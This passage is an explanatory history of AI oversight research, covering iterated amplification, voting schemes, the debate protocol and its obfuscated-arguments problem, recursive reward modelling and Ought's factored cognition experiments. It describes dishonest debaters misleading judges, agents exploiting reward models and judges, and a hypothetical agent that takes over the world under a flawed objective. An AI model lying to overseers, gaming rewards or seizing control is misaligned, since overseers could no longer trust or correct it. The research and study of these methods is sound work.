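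For the final test, the researchers bought the 40 most popular books of 2020, which the models had not seen, and had two people read each one, write a summary and rate the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's. Many read like lists of events. Ratings for complete books were also well below those for any single step, because errors in the lower-level summaries accumulated.

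Some of the errors came from dividing the work. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model, which saw only that passage, reported a proposal of marriage, but the rest of the chapter makes it clear that he wants a dance. Similarly, a clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and resentment that builds up through dozens of small remarks may be too faint to appear in any chapter's summary. The *Pride and Prejudice* error is evidence for Dai's objection about the radiologist and the scan.

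Training on the upper levels did not help either. A model trained only on the first part of each tree (one group of passages and the summary above them) did about as well on whole books as one trained on every level. When the team continued training their largest model on the full tree, it became noticeably worse, and they reported results for the earlier version. One possible cause is that each round of training changes the lower summaries, so the upper levels always receive text unlike what the model trained on.

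The book project used only half of the method. It amplified the human judges with a model's summaries but never distilled the tree into a model that summarises a book in one go, which would have needed a much longer input than GPT-3 allowed. Later language models can read a whole novel at once, so the reason to split a book is now the time people need to check a summary, which has not changed.

Filan (2021) interviewed Christiano in December 2021, after Christiano had left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center. Training one model on another's answers has since become routine, but the teacher is usually a larger model, not a person with assistants. Work on training without outside judges still cites the 2018 paper, as in *RLSR* (2025), where models supply their own rewards. Like amplification, this method is intended to work without known correct answers, but it drops the human whose way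 of combining answers was meant to define a good one.

### Three votes

Amplification makes agents more capable, but small errors add up, as in the tree of 121 people. If each of ten agents has a 1 per cent chance of ruining their joint answer, the group fails 9.6 per cent of the time.

On 20 October 2016 Christiano proposed a remedy, reliability amplification, based on an old method in engineering. Three machines do the same calculation and a majority vote decides. Lyons worked out the reliability of such a system for computer hardware. If each machine fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the vote fails with probability

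3p² − 2p³

because at least two machines have to fail together. With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 0.03 per cent.

If voting comes before the group of ten combines its answers, the group fails about 0.3 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for each starting agent, so repeated rounds make the system steadily more reliable. The starting agent has to be fairly reliable already, because if its failure rate is above about 3.5 per cent, the same procedure makes the system worse in every round.

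Two good advisers may recommend different actions, so their outputs cannot simply be checked for agreement like the results of machines that do arithmetic. Christiano therefore proposed that three agents discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and vote for every suggestion they approve of. The system then picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes. If one agent is malicious, the other two need at least some ability to recognise a bad suggestion. In his example of agents without this ability, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and agents with different good answers cannot agree that they are all good. No vote can then bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

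Long plans are harder still, because each honest agent may have its own sound plan, and choosing one agent's first move commits the group to a plan the other two don't understand. If that agent then fails, nobody can take over, so Christiano required the agents to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue. He also required them to be about equally capable, since a malicious superintelligence could win any argument with two honest humans.

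Discussion takes time that each agent could have spent thinking, so voting costs some capability. Christiano expressed the trade-off as a condition. Suppose one step of capability amplification raises capability by Δ′ and multiplies the failure rate by R′, while one step of reliability amplification lowers capability by Δ and divides the failure rate by R. The two together make progress if

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

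so the capability gained for each unit of reliability lost must exceed the capability lost for each unit of reliability gained. He thought this quite plausible but "definitely not a sure thing".

The figure of 0.03 per cent assumes that errors are independent, as readers of his post soon pointed out. Three copies of one model, given the same question, may well make the same mistake. *Error correction works with above-chance oracles and decorrelated checks*, a note on voting with language models, argues that such correlated errors are the main constraint on the method. It also describes MAKER, a recent system that voted across independent samples from a language model and completed a million steps without an error. MAKER could check its steps by fixed rules, but nobody can do that for most of the questions Christiano had in mind.

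### Questions that break the agent

Voting also fails on questions that the agent usually answers badly. If each of three agents has a 60 per cent chance of answering badly, the majority answers badly about 65 per cent of the time. Christiano treated such questions as a separate problem and called the remedy security amplification.

The risk here depends on how hard harmful questions are to find, not how common they are. An attacker who searches carefully might find one even if only one in a trillion possible questions is harmful. If finding one takes an astronomical amount of work, no one will encounter one in practice.

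*Universality and security amplification* defines an attack as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating with the person it is talking to. Christiano hopes that a large group of agents can resist such attacks by dividing a long message into simpler pieces, much like Ought's defence for HCH. If the group is harder to attack than its members, it can train the next agent, and further rounds might make attacks harder still. The method shares the weakness of the book summaries, because no agent sees the whole message.

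### The Chinese Room Bureaucracy

In March 2018 Yudkowsky wrote down why he thought the whole scheme would fail. *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) contains his objections, interspersed with Christiano's replies.

Yudkowsky first attacked the lemma that a group of aligned agents is aligned, using a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. Searle used this example to argue that following rules is not understanding. Yudkowsky argued that even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the man cannot use it to order the food he likes. Similarly, he argued, good people who each perform a small step cannot make a plan good if none of them understands it. He called Christiano's arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy".

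As an example, he took agents that start out knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and stop at the end of that day. He asked how any number of them, working one after another, could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a technique for training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. The only way he could see was for them to carry out the steps of a smarter program that they didn't understand, and then their good intentions would have no influence on the result.

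Christiano answered that misalignment comes from particular optimisation pressures, and did not defend the lemma as a general truth. He planned to start with weak agents free of harmful optimisation, combine them without adding any, and repeat. He agreed that if aligned agents ended up running an unaligned optimiser, "we're back to square one". He thought the way to find out whether large tasks can be divided into small ones without this happening was to experiment on simple cases. The puzzles he published that October could not settle the question, because they supplied the rules for dividing questions in advance.

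The two also disagreed about imitation, which Yudkowsky considered the most interesting idea in the proposal. Suppose designers train a system to write a program that solves Rubik's cubes. They can easily test whether the program solves the cubes, but not whether it also does something else, such as making the computer's memory send out mobile-phone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would not have this problem, since it would have the person's properties and no others.

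But Yudkowsky argued that imitating a person perfectly is harder than outperforming them. People are much smarter than a pocket calculator, yet they cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. A system able to imitate a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities and more, so it would already be the dangerous superintelligence that the scheme was meant to help control. If designers settled for an imitation that people couldn't tell from a human, it could have any harmful property that people couldn't detect.

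Christiano agreed and said he had never relied on perfect imitation. He expected his imitations to be worse than people at many things, and wanted to ensure that this made them less competent but not hostile. His plan for this depended on informed oversight and on ways of finding or ruling out an agent's worst behaviour before using the agent. He said he would largely accept that his approach was doomed if someone proved either impossible.

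Christiano had earlier suggested obtaining trustworthy imitations by training a million different predictors, testing them wherever they disagreed, and discarding those that turned out wrong. Yudkowsky tentatively estimated that this could take 14 million tests, each requiring a day of one person's thinking, or about 38,000 years of work in total, on top of running every calculation a million times. He thought a project could still succeed if it ran at most perhaps 20 times slower than its rivals. Christiano set the limit lower, considering a tenfold slowdown almost hopeless, and had already become pessimistic about the million predictors.

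Commenters on the post returned to the example of evolution, which had not made people want as many children as possible. Christiano replied that evolution did nothing to prevent this, whereas developers can test a system in situations where its goals might differ from theirs, and that evolution had no overseer nearly as clever as its product. He thought people could probably breed a race of docile superhumans with existing techniques. Another participant guessed Yudkowsky would answer that a learner powerful enough to produce even the first, weak agent might already contain dangerous optimisation of its own.

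### Aligned in which circumstances?

Armstrong thought ALBA worked well in practice but had a more basic conceptual fault. He did not see how an agent could be "aligned at capacity *c*", with alignment and capability as separate properties.

He described a hypothetical reward that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary life and in a few strange situations that people have imagined. The human trains A1 on it, B1 passes it on to A2, and every test confirms the match. Eventually one agent is powerful enough to take over the world. It does so with its overseer's full agreement, since they have the same objective, and then creates conditions that no one considered, in which the reward has little to do with happiness. The objective was wrong from the start and never changed, but it was harmless until an agent had enough power to create those conditions.

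Christiano replied that by "aligned" he simply meant that the agent is doing its best to do what people want. If people clearly want to keep control, an agent that replaces their control with a fixed objective is not doing that. He added that one can try to help somebody, even an alien, without knowing everything they want. He conceded that a system might generalise catastrophically to new situations, but said this was a problem for any kind of machine learning and should be solved separately. Armstrong wrote that catastrophic generalisation probably summed up his whole objection.

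Christiano and Armstrong therefore disagree less than it first seems. Christiano's definition answers the objection if a system can learn "trying to help" from ordinary cases and keep it in extraordinary ones. If the system instead learns an objective that only looks like trying to help, Armstrong's story follows. Another participant noted that in ALBA the later overseers give better feedback than the human could, and so might recognise a strange case as strange, but this helps only if the earlier rounds gave them the right objective.

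*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* questions what would count as evidence for ALBA, since the argument for it consists of claims that various parts could plausibly work, and nobody has a mathematical model of human reasoning precise enough to prove any of them. The scheme also covers only systems that get their abilities by learning from feedback. An AI system that got its abilities another way, such as reasoning by explicit rules, might have no safe equivalent.

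Christiano largely accepted the description. He thought learning systems were the more urgent case and the harder one to make safe. He didn't expect a formal proof, and aimed for an argument from plausible assumptions with very good evidence for them. One commenter wondered what evidence could show that a process containing a learned imitation of a human reasons well. Christiano answered that he uses a toaster without understanding how its engineer thinks, because he was able to watch a less capable person build it. The comparison fits his scheme, in which the overseer is always smarter than the agent, but it assumes that the overseer can see everything the builder does.

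### Safeguards inside the training loop

The final ALBA agent has none of the three oracle safeguards that limit contact with the world. It takes actions, which rules out *answers only* and *confinement*, and there is no limit on what it can say, which rules out *narrow output*. The 2018 agent only answers questions, but Christiano and colleagues presented this as a choice for that paper, not as a safeguard. Yudkowsky thought the scheme would need confinement. In his view, an untrusted system clever enough to imitate people would have to learn inside a Faraday cage from a fixed set of examples, without choosing its own questions.

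*Reset* remains as a rule about reward. ALBA's overseer rates each decision separately, and the book project treated each summary as a complete episode whose score did not affect the others. The model saw its earlier summaries as context, so information could still pass between steps.

*Counterfactual scoring* depends on how the agent learns. An imitator is scored against an answer that its overseer worked out without reading the imitator's answer to that question, so it cannot earn a better score by persuading the overseer. It still influences the overseer's answer indirectly, because copies of the imitator answered the smaller questions the overseer relied on. An agent trained by reward lacks this protection, because the overseer reads the answer it rates.

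The training signal again comes from *random checking*, in which only a random sample of the agent's answers needs a resource-intensive amplified judgment. The 2018 experiments used 6,000 to 24,000 queries, so relatively few human decisions might be enough when the rule for dividing questions is simple.

Christiano's vote of three agents is a weaker form of Armstrong's *comparison of separate oracles*. Armstrong wanted oracles with different designs and motives that could not communicate, whereas Christiano's agents come from the same training process and discuss the question before they vote.

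## Debate and recursive reward modelling, 2018–2020

Iterated amplification depends on a person who can divide a question well and combine the answers. Two schemes proposed in 2018 require less of that person. In debate, two AI systems argue over an answer and a human decides which won. In recursive reward modelling, a human judges one AI system's work with help from another system trained earlier.

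### A cat, a dog and one pixel

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei describe a zero-sum game that a model learns by playing against itself. Two agents receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. The agents choose their own answers and may agree, so neither has to lie. After training, users can take the opening answer without running the debate, because an agent that expects a challenge should open with an answer it can defend.

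The researchers built a website where people could try a version of the game. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees a blank background. The players can write what they like and draw boxes on the background, but each may reveal only one pixel of the photograph in the whole game.

Suppose the image shows a cat, and Bob has to argue that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small box and says the cat's green eye is at its centre. Bob can't admit that there is an eye there, so he says the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the box, and Bob has to make something up about those places too. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and Alice reveals it.

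Irving and colleagues' central claim, which they treat as something to test, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They found lying extremely difficult in their informal games about what a photograph showed. Bob, the liar, needed a new lie to protect each old one, while Alice, his honest opponent, had to disprove only one of them. But few judges have strong prior opinions about whether a photograph shows a cat, and Irving and colleagues worried that on other subjects people might believe whatever they wanted to hear.

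A debate can be short because it follows one line of argument. In the tree of 121 people who considered laser eye surgery, it would visit only five, one at each level, chosen by the debaters. Counting prime numbers shows why one path can be enough. Suppose Alice says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. Bob objects, so she has to say how many are in each half. If she gives the true figure of 15 for the numbers up to 50, she has to claim 11 for the rest, which is one too many, and Bob chooses that half. She divides it again, and each time the count for at least one half has to be wrong. After seven divisions she is claiming that 99 is prime, and the judge only has to notice that 99 is 9 × 11. With a billion numbers, 30 divisions would be enough.

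Irving and colleagues proved more generally that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class in which Hubinger first placed weak HCH. But perfect play may take unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the correct count for every half, and the theorem provides no method for finding it.

### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

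The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that had learned to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen bright pixels. Two players saw the whole image. The honest player argued for the true digit and the liar for another, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel each. The judge then decided which of the two digits the pixels fitted better. The experimenters played out all nine possible lies for each image, so the honest player had to beat every one. The table gives the percentage of images the judge got right.

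| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can switch digits | Debate, liar names one digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

Requiring players to commit to an answer at the start made most of the difference, because a liar who can change the story halfway has many more ways to win. Most of the successful lies passed off a digit as one with an extra stroke, such as a 5 as an 8. Players could reveal only bright pixels, so an honest player could not refute the lie by pointing to the dark gap that a real 8 would have filled.

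The players were untrained and chose each move by simulating 10,000 games with full access to the judge, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn to debate this way. The researchers deliberately gave the players more information than the judge, as a substitute for greater intelligence.

### Reviewers for an artificial researcher

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), published by a team at DeepMind in November 2018, addressed the same difficulty by learning the reward from users. Users give feedback on what an agent does, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the agent trains on the predictions, so people don't have to watch every action. The method assumes that a machine can learn what users intend and that judging an outcome is usually easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question,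 where the answer alone gives the user nothing to examine, but it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation.

For some work even the judging is too hard. A person can't easily assess a long program in machine code, or the effects of a new gene on an ecosystem. Leike and colleagues' remedy was to repeat the procedure:

1. Users train an agent, A1, on tasks that they can judge unaided.
2. A1 helps them judge a harder kind of task. It might summarise a mass of data, supply background or solve a part of the problem that they have set aside for it. Their feedback trains a reward model, and the reward model trains A2.
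3. A2 helps the users judge the work of A3, and so on.

Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. In one of the paper's examples, users want an agent to run a series of experiments and write a research paper. They train a second agent to review it by checking that the experiments were done correctly, that the text reports them accurately, and that the result is new and interesting. The users then judge the research paper with the help of this review. The first agent does the research itself, whereas Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle named a promising research project for people to carry out.

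Leike and colleagues described recursive reward modelling as a form of iterated amplification that learns from reward instead of imitation. Because it learns from reward, it too may learn to produce whatever its judges overrate. In an earlier experiment with Atari games, an agent trained against a fixed reward model received rising predicted scores while its real score collapsed. The team recommended updating the reward model throughout training so that people could correct loopholes as the agent found them.

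The review also has to be complete. If nobody checks whether the artificial researcher chose its examples fairly, training may push that choice in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggested that one helper agent could list what to check and another could look for omissions. They left open whether small mistakes by one helper would grow into larger ones in the next. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that users would also need tools for looking inside the agent, in case it had learned to pursue something other than what they rewarded.

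Researchers have tested only parts of the scheme. In the 2021 book project, people judged summaries with the help of lower-level ones, and in later work models wrote criticisms of other models' output. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews that work. The criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries and programs, though the critics sometimes invented flaws. Larger models were better critics, but their own output was also harder to criticise. The scheme works only if models' ability to criticise improves faster than their output becomes harder to criticise.

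### An ice cube with a bubble in it

OpenAI meanwhile tried debate with people in all three roles. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes the experiments from the second half of 2019, which used questions from a book of physics puzzles. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. (It stays the same, because the ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing.) One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 per cent of the time after reading for at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because a training method needs honesty to have a systematic advantage rather than just a slight one.

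Free discussion did not reliably favour the honest debater, even with clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. When asked whether ice of uneven density would change the result, one dishonest debater claimed not to understand the question and asked another in return. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered.

The team therefore divided debates into rounds. In each round, both debaters supported their position with two to four short claims and objected to the other's claims. One disputed objection became the only subject of the next round, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest dispute. This made vagueness more useful to the dishonest debater, because a debater with only 250 characters to explain an unfamiliar idea could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient.

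Cross-examination lets a debater question a copy of the opponent, taken at the moment the opponent made the disputed statement. The copy doesn't know what was said later in the debate, and copies can't talk to one another, so a liar who hasn't settled every detail beforehand will give conflicting answers that the questioner can quote. Human debaters can approximate this by playing in teams of two and answering separately.

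The debates also needed a rule for judging probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98 per cent likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the other says 99.99 per cent. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the debater who exaggerated wins 98 times in 100. The team switched to a proper scoring rule, of the kind Armstrong and O'Rourke had used for their oracle.

### The flaw that neither side can find

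In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that the rules still provided no way to answer one kind of dishonest argument. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem and illustrated it with a number several hundred digits long.

The question is whether 8,051 is prime. Honest uses a quick test. If 8,051 were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,050 by it would leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't, so 8,051 is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal a divisor. Dishonest replies with 88 claims, one for each number from 2 to 89, that the number does not divide 8,051. If all the claims are true, 8,051 is prime, because any number that isn't prime has a divisor between 2 and its square root, here about 89.7.

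Exactly one of the 88 claims is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Anyone could find it by doing 88 divisions, but if the number had several hundred digits, nobody could finish the search. The same problem arises here if neither debater can do the divisions. Honest then has to guess which claim to dispute and has a 1 in 88 chance of choosing the one about 83. Otherwise, the judge checks the claim, finds it true and gives Dishonest the win.

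Honest can object that Dishonest's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, but Dishonest can make the same objection to the proof that the quick test works. A judge who checks one step of either argument will probably find that it holds. To tell the arguments apart, the judge has to check most of the steps, so the debate saves no work.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because a judge might learn that searching for divisors is a suspicious way to argue. The physics questions worried them more because, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument of this sort for every one they had studied, and it would look like an honest argument. The debater finds a substantive claim that supports the wrong answer and has about an even chance of being true, then finds another such claim to support that one, and so on. After many rounds, the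 debater is either defending something true or has a set of false claims to build on. Honest arguments also grew long. Two that they wrote out had about 30 steps each before they were half finished, and the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano concluded that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check or would still hold if a few of its steps were wrong. An expert may be rightly confident of something without being able to explain why in steps a layperson can follow. They thought this problem might limit amplification as much as debate.

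### Betting on where the error is

Later theory tried to remove the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which a debater with limited computing power can win with the correct answer, but only by writing out the whole argument in steps that a human could judge. This rules out obfuscated arguments, but the debate is no longer a single short path through the tree of possible arguments.

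*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) still follows a single path through the argument but changes the second debater's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true instead of looking for a false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she earns a reward proportional to his error, and if she is wrong, she loses the same amount. That claim becomes the subject of the next round, and human judgment settles the last round.

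Suppose Alice says that 8,051 is prime and gives her 88 claims. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that one is false, and he gives each claim a probability of 87/88. If Alice picks the claim about 61 and calls Bob's figure too low, she is right and gains 1/88. If she picks the claim about 83, she loses 87/88. If she picks at random, her average gain is zero. She could do better only if she knew which number is the divisor. She also earns a reward at the start if Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer, but he gives "prime" a probability close to zero, so she would have earned more by telling the truth.

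Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob, with computing power comparable to Alice's, can always find probabilities that she can't usefully dispute. The computing power he needs grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so in a real protocol Alice would divide her answer into a handful of claims at a time instead of 88.

*Honest arguments must tolerate small doubts.* Otherwise Bob can defeat a true conclusion by doubting every step a little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's sensitivity to such doubts with a number, ρ. If each claim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the published studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most of them do. Then ρ is 4, so a 1 per cent doubt about each study puts the conclusion in doubt by at most 4 per cent. In a chain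 of 88 claims that all have to be true, ρ is 88, and the same doubt could amount to 88 per cent. Alice loses even when she is right if she has only arguments of this kind, and the long honest arguments about physics were mostly chains.

The July 2026 version corrects the original main theorem, which defined this tolerance wrongly. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed the error. Under the corrected theorem, a liar no longer gains from obfuscation on average, but people can no longer get true answers that only a fragile argument supports.

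### Judges of 2026

By the mid-2020s, language models could play both the debaters and the judge. According to Elasky and colleagues' review, debate helped most when the debaters could quote from a passage that the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see everything, the gains shrank or vanished, which suggests that much of the benefit came from finding quotations rather than from better reasoning.

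Their own experiment had no hidden passage. One model wrote a program or solved a visual puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the first model defends its solution unopposed. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models and made no measurable difference in the other two. The score rose largely because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions, which matters in training because a model rewarded for a wrong solution learns to produce more like it.

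In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge also checked less after hearing the critic, relying on the critic's word instead. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. More surprisingly, removing the rebuttals changed nothing, since one independent criticism gave nearly all the benefit. A single critic who helps a judge is close to one step of recursive reward modelling, so this result is as much evidence for Leike's reviewer as for debate. The experiment didn't cover training, where the threat of a rebuttal might still matter.

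*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges on ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. By design, about half the judges started with a false general belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after debate. After consultancy it went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no real change.

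Debate did correct people, but 57.6 per cent is not far above chance and is far below OpenAI's 90 per cent. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that rise, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was far from statistically significant. Voting weighted by the judges did better, at 65.3 per cent.

Results with model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, though that drop could be due to chance. When several copies of one model discussed a case, a minority with the right answer abandoned it more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. This counts against the hope that truth has a natural advantage, at least among identical judges. The pattern reversed in panels of different models.

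*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models argue better for what they believe, which offers some support for the original claim. However, its questions had no agreed right answer, and a sincerely mistaken model would have the same advantage.

There is less evidence about debate as a training method, which is the use Irving and colleagues intended. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. They cite another that gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training by an AI judge. Elasky and colleagues cite a comparison of four oversight games in which debate did best, but every game worked less well as the overseen system grew stronger.

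### Rivals who read each other

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate as a way to get advice safely from highly capable AI systems, which was also the purpose of an oracle. Debate returns to *comparison of separate oracles* but reverses Armstrong's conditions, since debaters can be copies of one model and each reads and answers everything the other says. Only one debater can win, which should keep them from colluding. Cross-examination restores some of Armstrong's isolation, since it works only if the copies being questioned can't confer.

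Basic debate keeps the safeguard of *answers only*, though Irving and colleagues also allowed for a separate debate over each action of a robot. Recursive reward modelling drops this safeguard, letting an artificial researcher run experiments whose results users judge afterwards. It also drops *confinement*, at least as a principle. Leike and colleagues say a correctly learned reward should prevent escape from containment, so the agent would stay within its limits because it had learned that users want it to.

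Debate keeps *narrow output* by limiting what the judge reads. The answer may be a hundred pages long, but the judge sees only the extracts the debaters reveal, and one debater can warn that the rest is dangerous without revealing it. Debate also keeps the reward half of *reset*, because each debate is a separate game. An agent trained by recursive reward modelling may have to plan over many steps, and Leike and colleagues set no such limit on it.

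Neither debate nor recursive reward modelling keeps *counterfactual scoring*. A debater is rewarded for persuading someone who reads its words, which is the incentive that Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures removed. The only protection is an opponent with an equal incentive to object. Both proposals still get their training signal from *random checking*. People judge some of the debates, or some of the agent's work, and a model trained to predict their verdicts judges the rest.

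## Ought's factored cognition experiments, 2018–2020

HCH and iterated amplification both assume that many people who each see a small part of a problem can together do what one person could do by thinking for a long time. The 2018 puzzles didn't test this assumption, because Christiano and his co-authors supplied the rule for dividing each puzzle. Ought, the San Francisco nonprofit that had compared ways of amplifying a question-answerer, set out to test it with people.

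Factored cognition was Ought's term for dividing the thinking that a hard question requires into small pieces, each of which someone can supervise without "the big picture" (Ought 2018). Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's co-founder and chief executive, stressed that this was a research question, not a method of alignment. Unless such division works, amplification has no obvious way to produce a system much more capable than the person it starts from, and even if it does work, somebody still has to explain how to train a safe AI system with it.

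### One workspace at a time

Ought's first tools date from 2018. Ben Weinstein-Raun built Patchwork, a command-line program. Its documentation, Ought's *Patchwork*, describes it as a test bed for HCH. A worker sees a single workspace containing one question. The worker can answer it, ask subquestions that open new workspaces, or follow a pointer to more information, but can't see the rest of the tree of workspaces.

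Patchwork also stored workers' actions, so the program could repeat them without asking anyone when an identical workspace came up again. Derek Elkins tested how far this could go in Affable, Patchwork's successor, using the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language that can express any computation. Ought reported that after people had worked through two short expressions, the program could evaluate every other expression in the language unaided. This was possible because the language has a few exact rules. Questions about a novel, by contrast, rarely come up twice in the same words, so people would have to do almost every step themselves.

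Mosaic, a web application, let several people work on one tree. Its scheduler assigned people to questions and made sure that subquestions were answered before the questions that depended on them. Ought tried two ways to keep each person's contribution small. One was a time budget, which a worker could use or pass on to subquestions. The other was a limit on the number of characters that could enter or leave a workspace. Participants found working under the time limit frantic, and Ought came to prefer limiting characters.

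### Ten minutes on someone else's program

Relay, the third tool, had no tree. Ben Goldhaber built it from an idea by Buck Shlegeris to see how people would divide a problem if nobody told them how. The problems came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a computer program. One asks how many ways there are to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player had ten minutes to take notes in a shared document and write code. The next player took over the notes and code, and so on until someone found the correct answer.

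The games ran from September to November 2018, and Goldhaber and his colleague Owain Evans published an account of them in July 2020. The 103 volunteer programmers spent 48 hours on 40 problems and solved four.

The players solved only four of the 40 problems, but they spent limited time on each. Ought's earlier, slightly lower count gives 281 turns, or about seven per problem. That is 70 minutes for a problem that one of the players would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve alone, and 15 of the problems got fewer than five turns. The result suggests that passing work on is inefficient, but it doesn't show that the other 36 problems were beyond the players. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that relay was probably less efficient for inexperienced players, since they had made no rigorous comparison.

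The longest game had 41 players, who worked for almost seven hours on a problem about numbers that contain every digit. They failed because one line of the program recorded the first digit incorrectly, and the program had grown so large that no one could find the mistake in ten minutes. In another game, players reached an answer after 13 turns, but it was wrong only in the eighth decimal place, which Project Euler doesn't accept. One successful game took just three turns, with each player quickly building on the work of the last.

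One player remembered opening a ten-page document of abandoned attempts with no clear next step. Sometimes reading the problem and the notes took up the whole turn. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Another player told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the problem alone in a single turn. If some of the four successes happened this way, they aren't examples of factored cognition. Before anyone played, Rohin Shah had guessed that the fifth player might work out the answer without using the notes.

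Ought blamed part of the failure on the players' inexperience. Players needed several turns to learn that the best use of a ten-minute turn was often to help the next player, for instance by restating the problem more simply or writing tests for the code. Most people didn't stay that long. Players' skill also varied so much that some couldn't have solved the problems alone, so Ought couldn't tell which failures came from dividing the work.

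### Reading tests in a tree

In November and December 2018, Ought also ran seven one-hour sessions using Mosaic. Each had seven to ten participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (an alignment research group) and similar organisations. In most sessions, they answered reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, with about 90 seconds for each workspace.

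A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so dividing the work made it at least six times as slow. The participants ran out of time on most questions. Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time, and responded by having some people see all the information and work without limits. These people directly answered the subquestions that everyone expected a tree to handle, which left the others free to work on the doubtful ones. (Ought called them oracles, but they were people, not AI systems.)

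Stuhlmüller's team judged that factored cognition looked "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". Stuhlmüller had already pointed out that the examples in Ought's presentation of the idea were limited to concrete divisions, such as splitting an estimate into two quantities. To solve problems far beyond the person at the top, a tree would need general procedures for learning and using new concepts, which are probably harder to get right. The sessions had not reached the problem of developing such procedures.

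### From answering to checking

In March 2019 Ought switched from factored generation, in which workers broke up the task of producing an answer, to factored evaluation, in which an expert produces the answer and workers break up the task of checking it. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a worker might decide whether "dog" or "cat" is the better answer to the question of which words are nouns.

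Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons for the change from factored generation to factored evaluation. If an expert or a trained model can already produce good answers, a tree of workers doesn't need to. Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku. Factored generation had required enormous trees for any interesting task. And a demonstration shows a model what to do but not how bad a near miss is, whereas evaluation gives a score that can be used in training. Stuhlmüller compared generation to amplification with imitation and evaluation to amplification with reward. The change therefore brought Ought closer to debate and recursive reward modelling, which also rely on judging being easier than doing.

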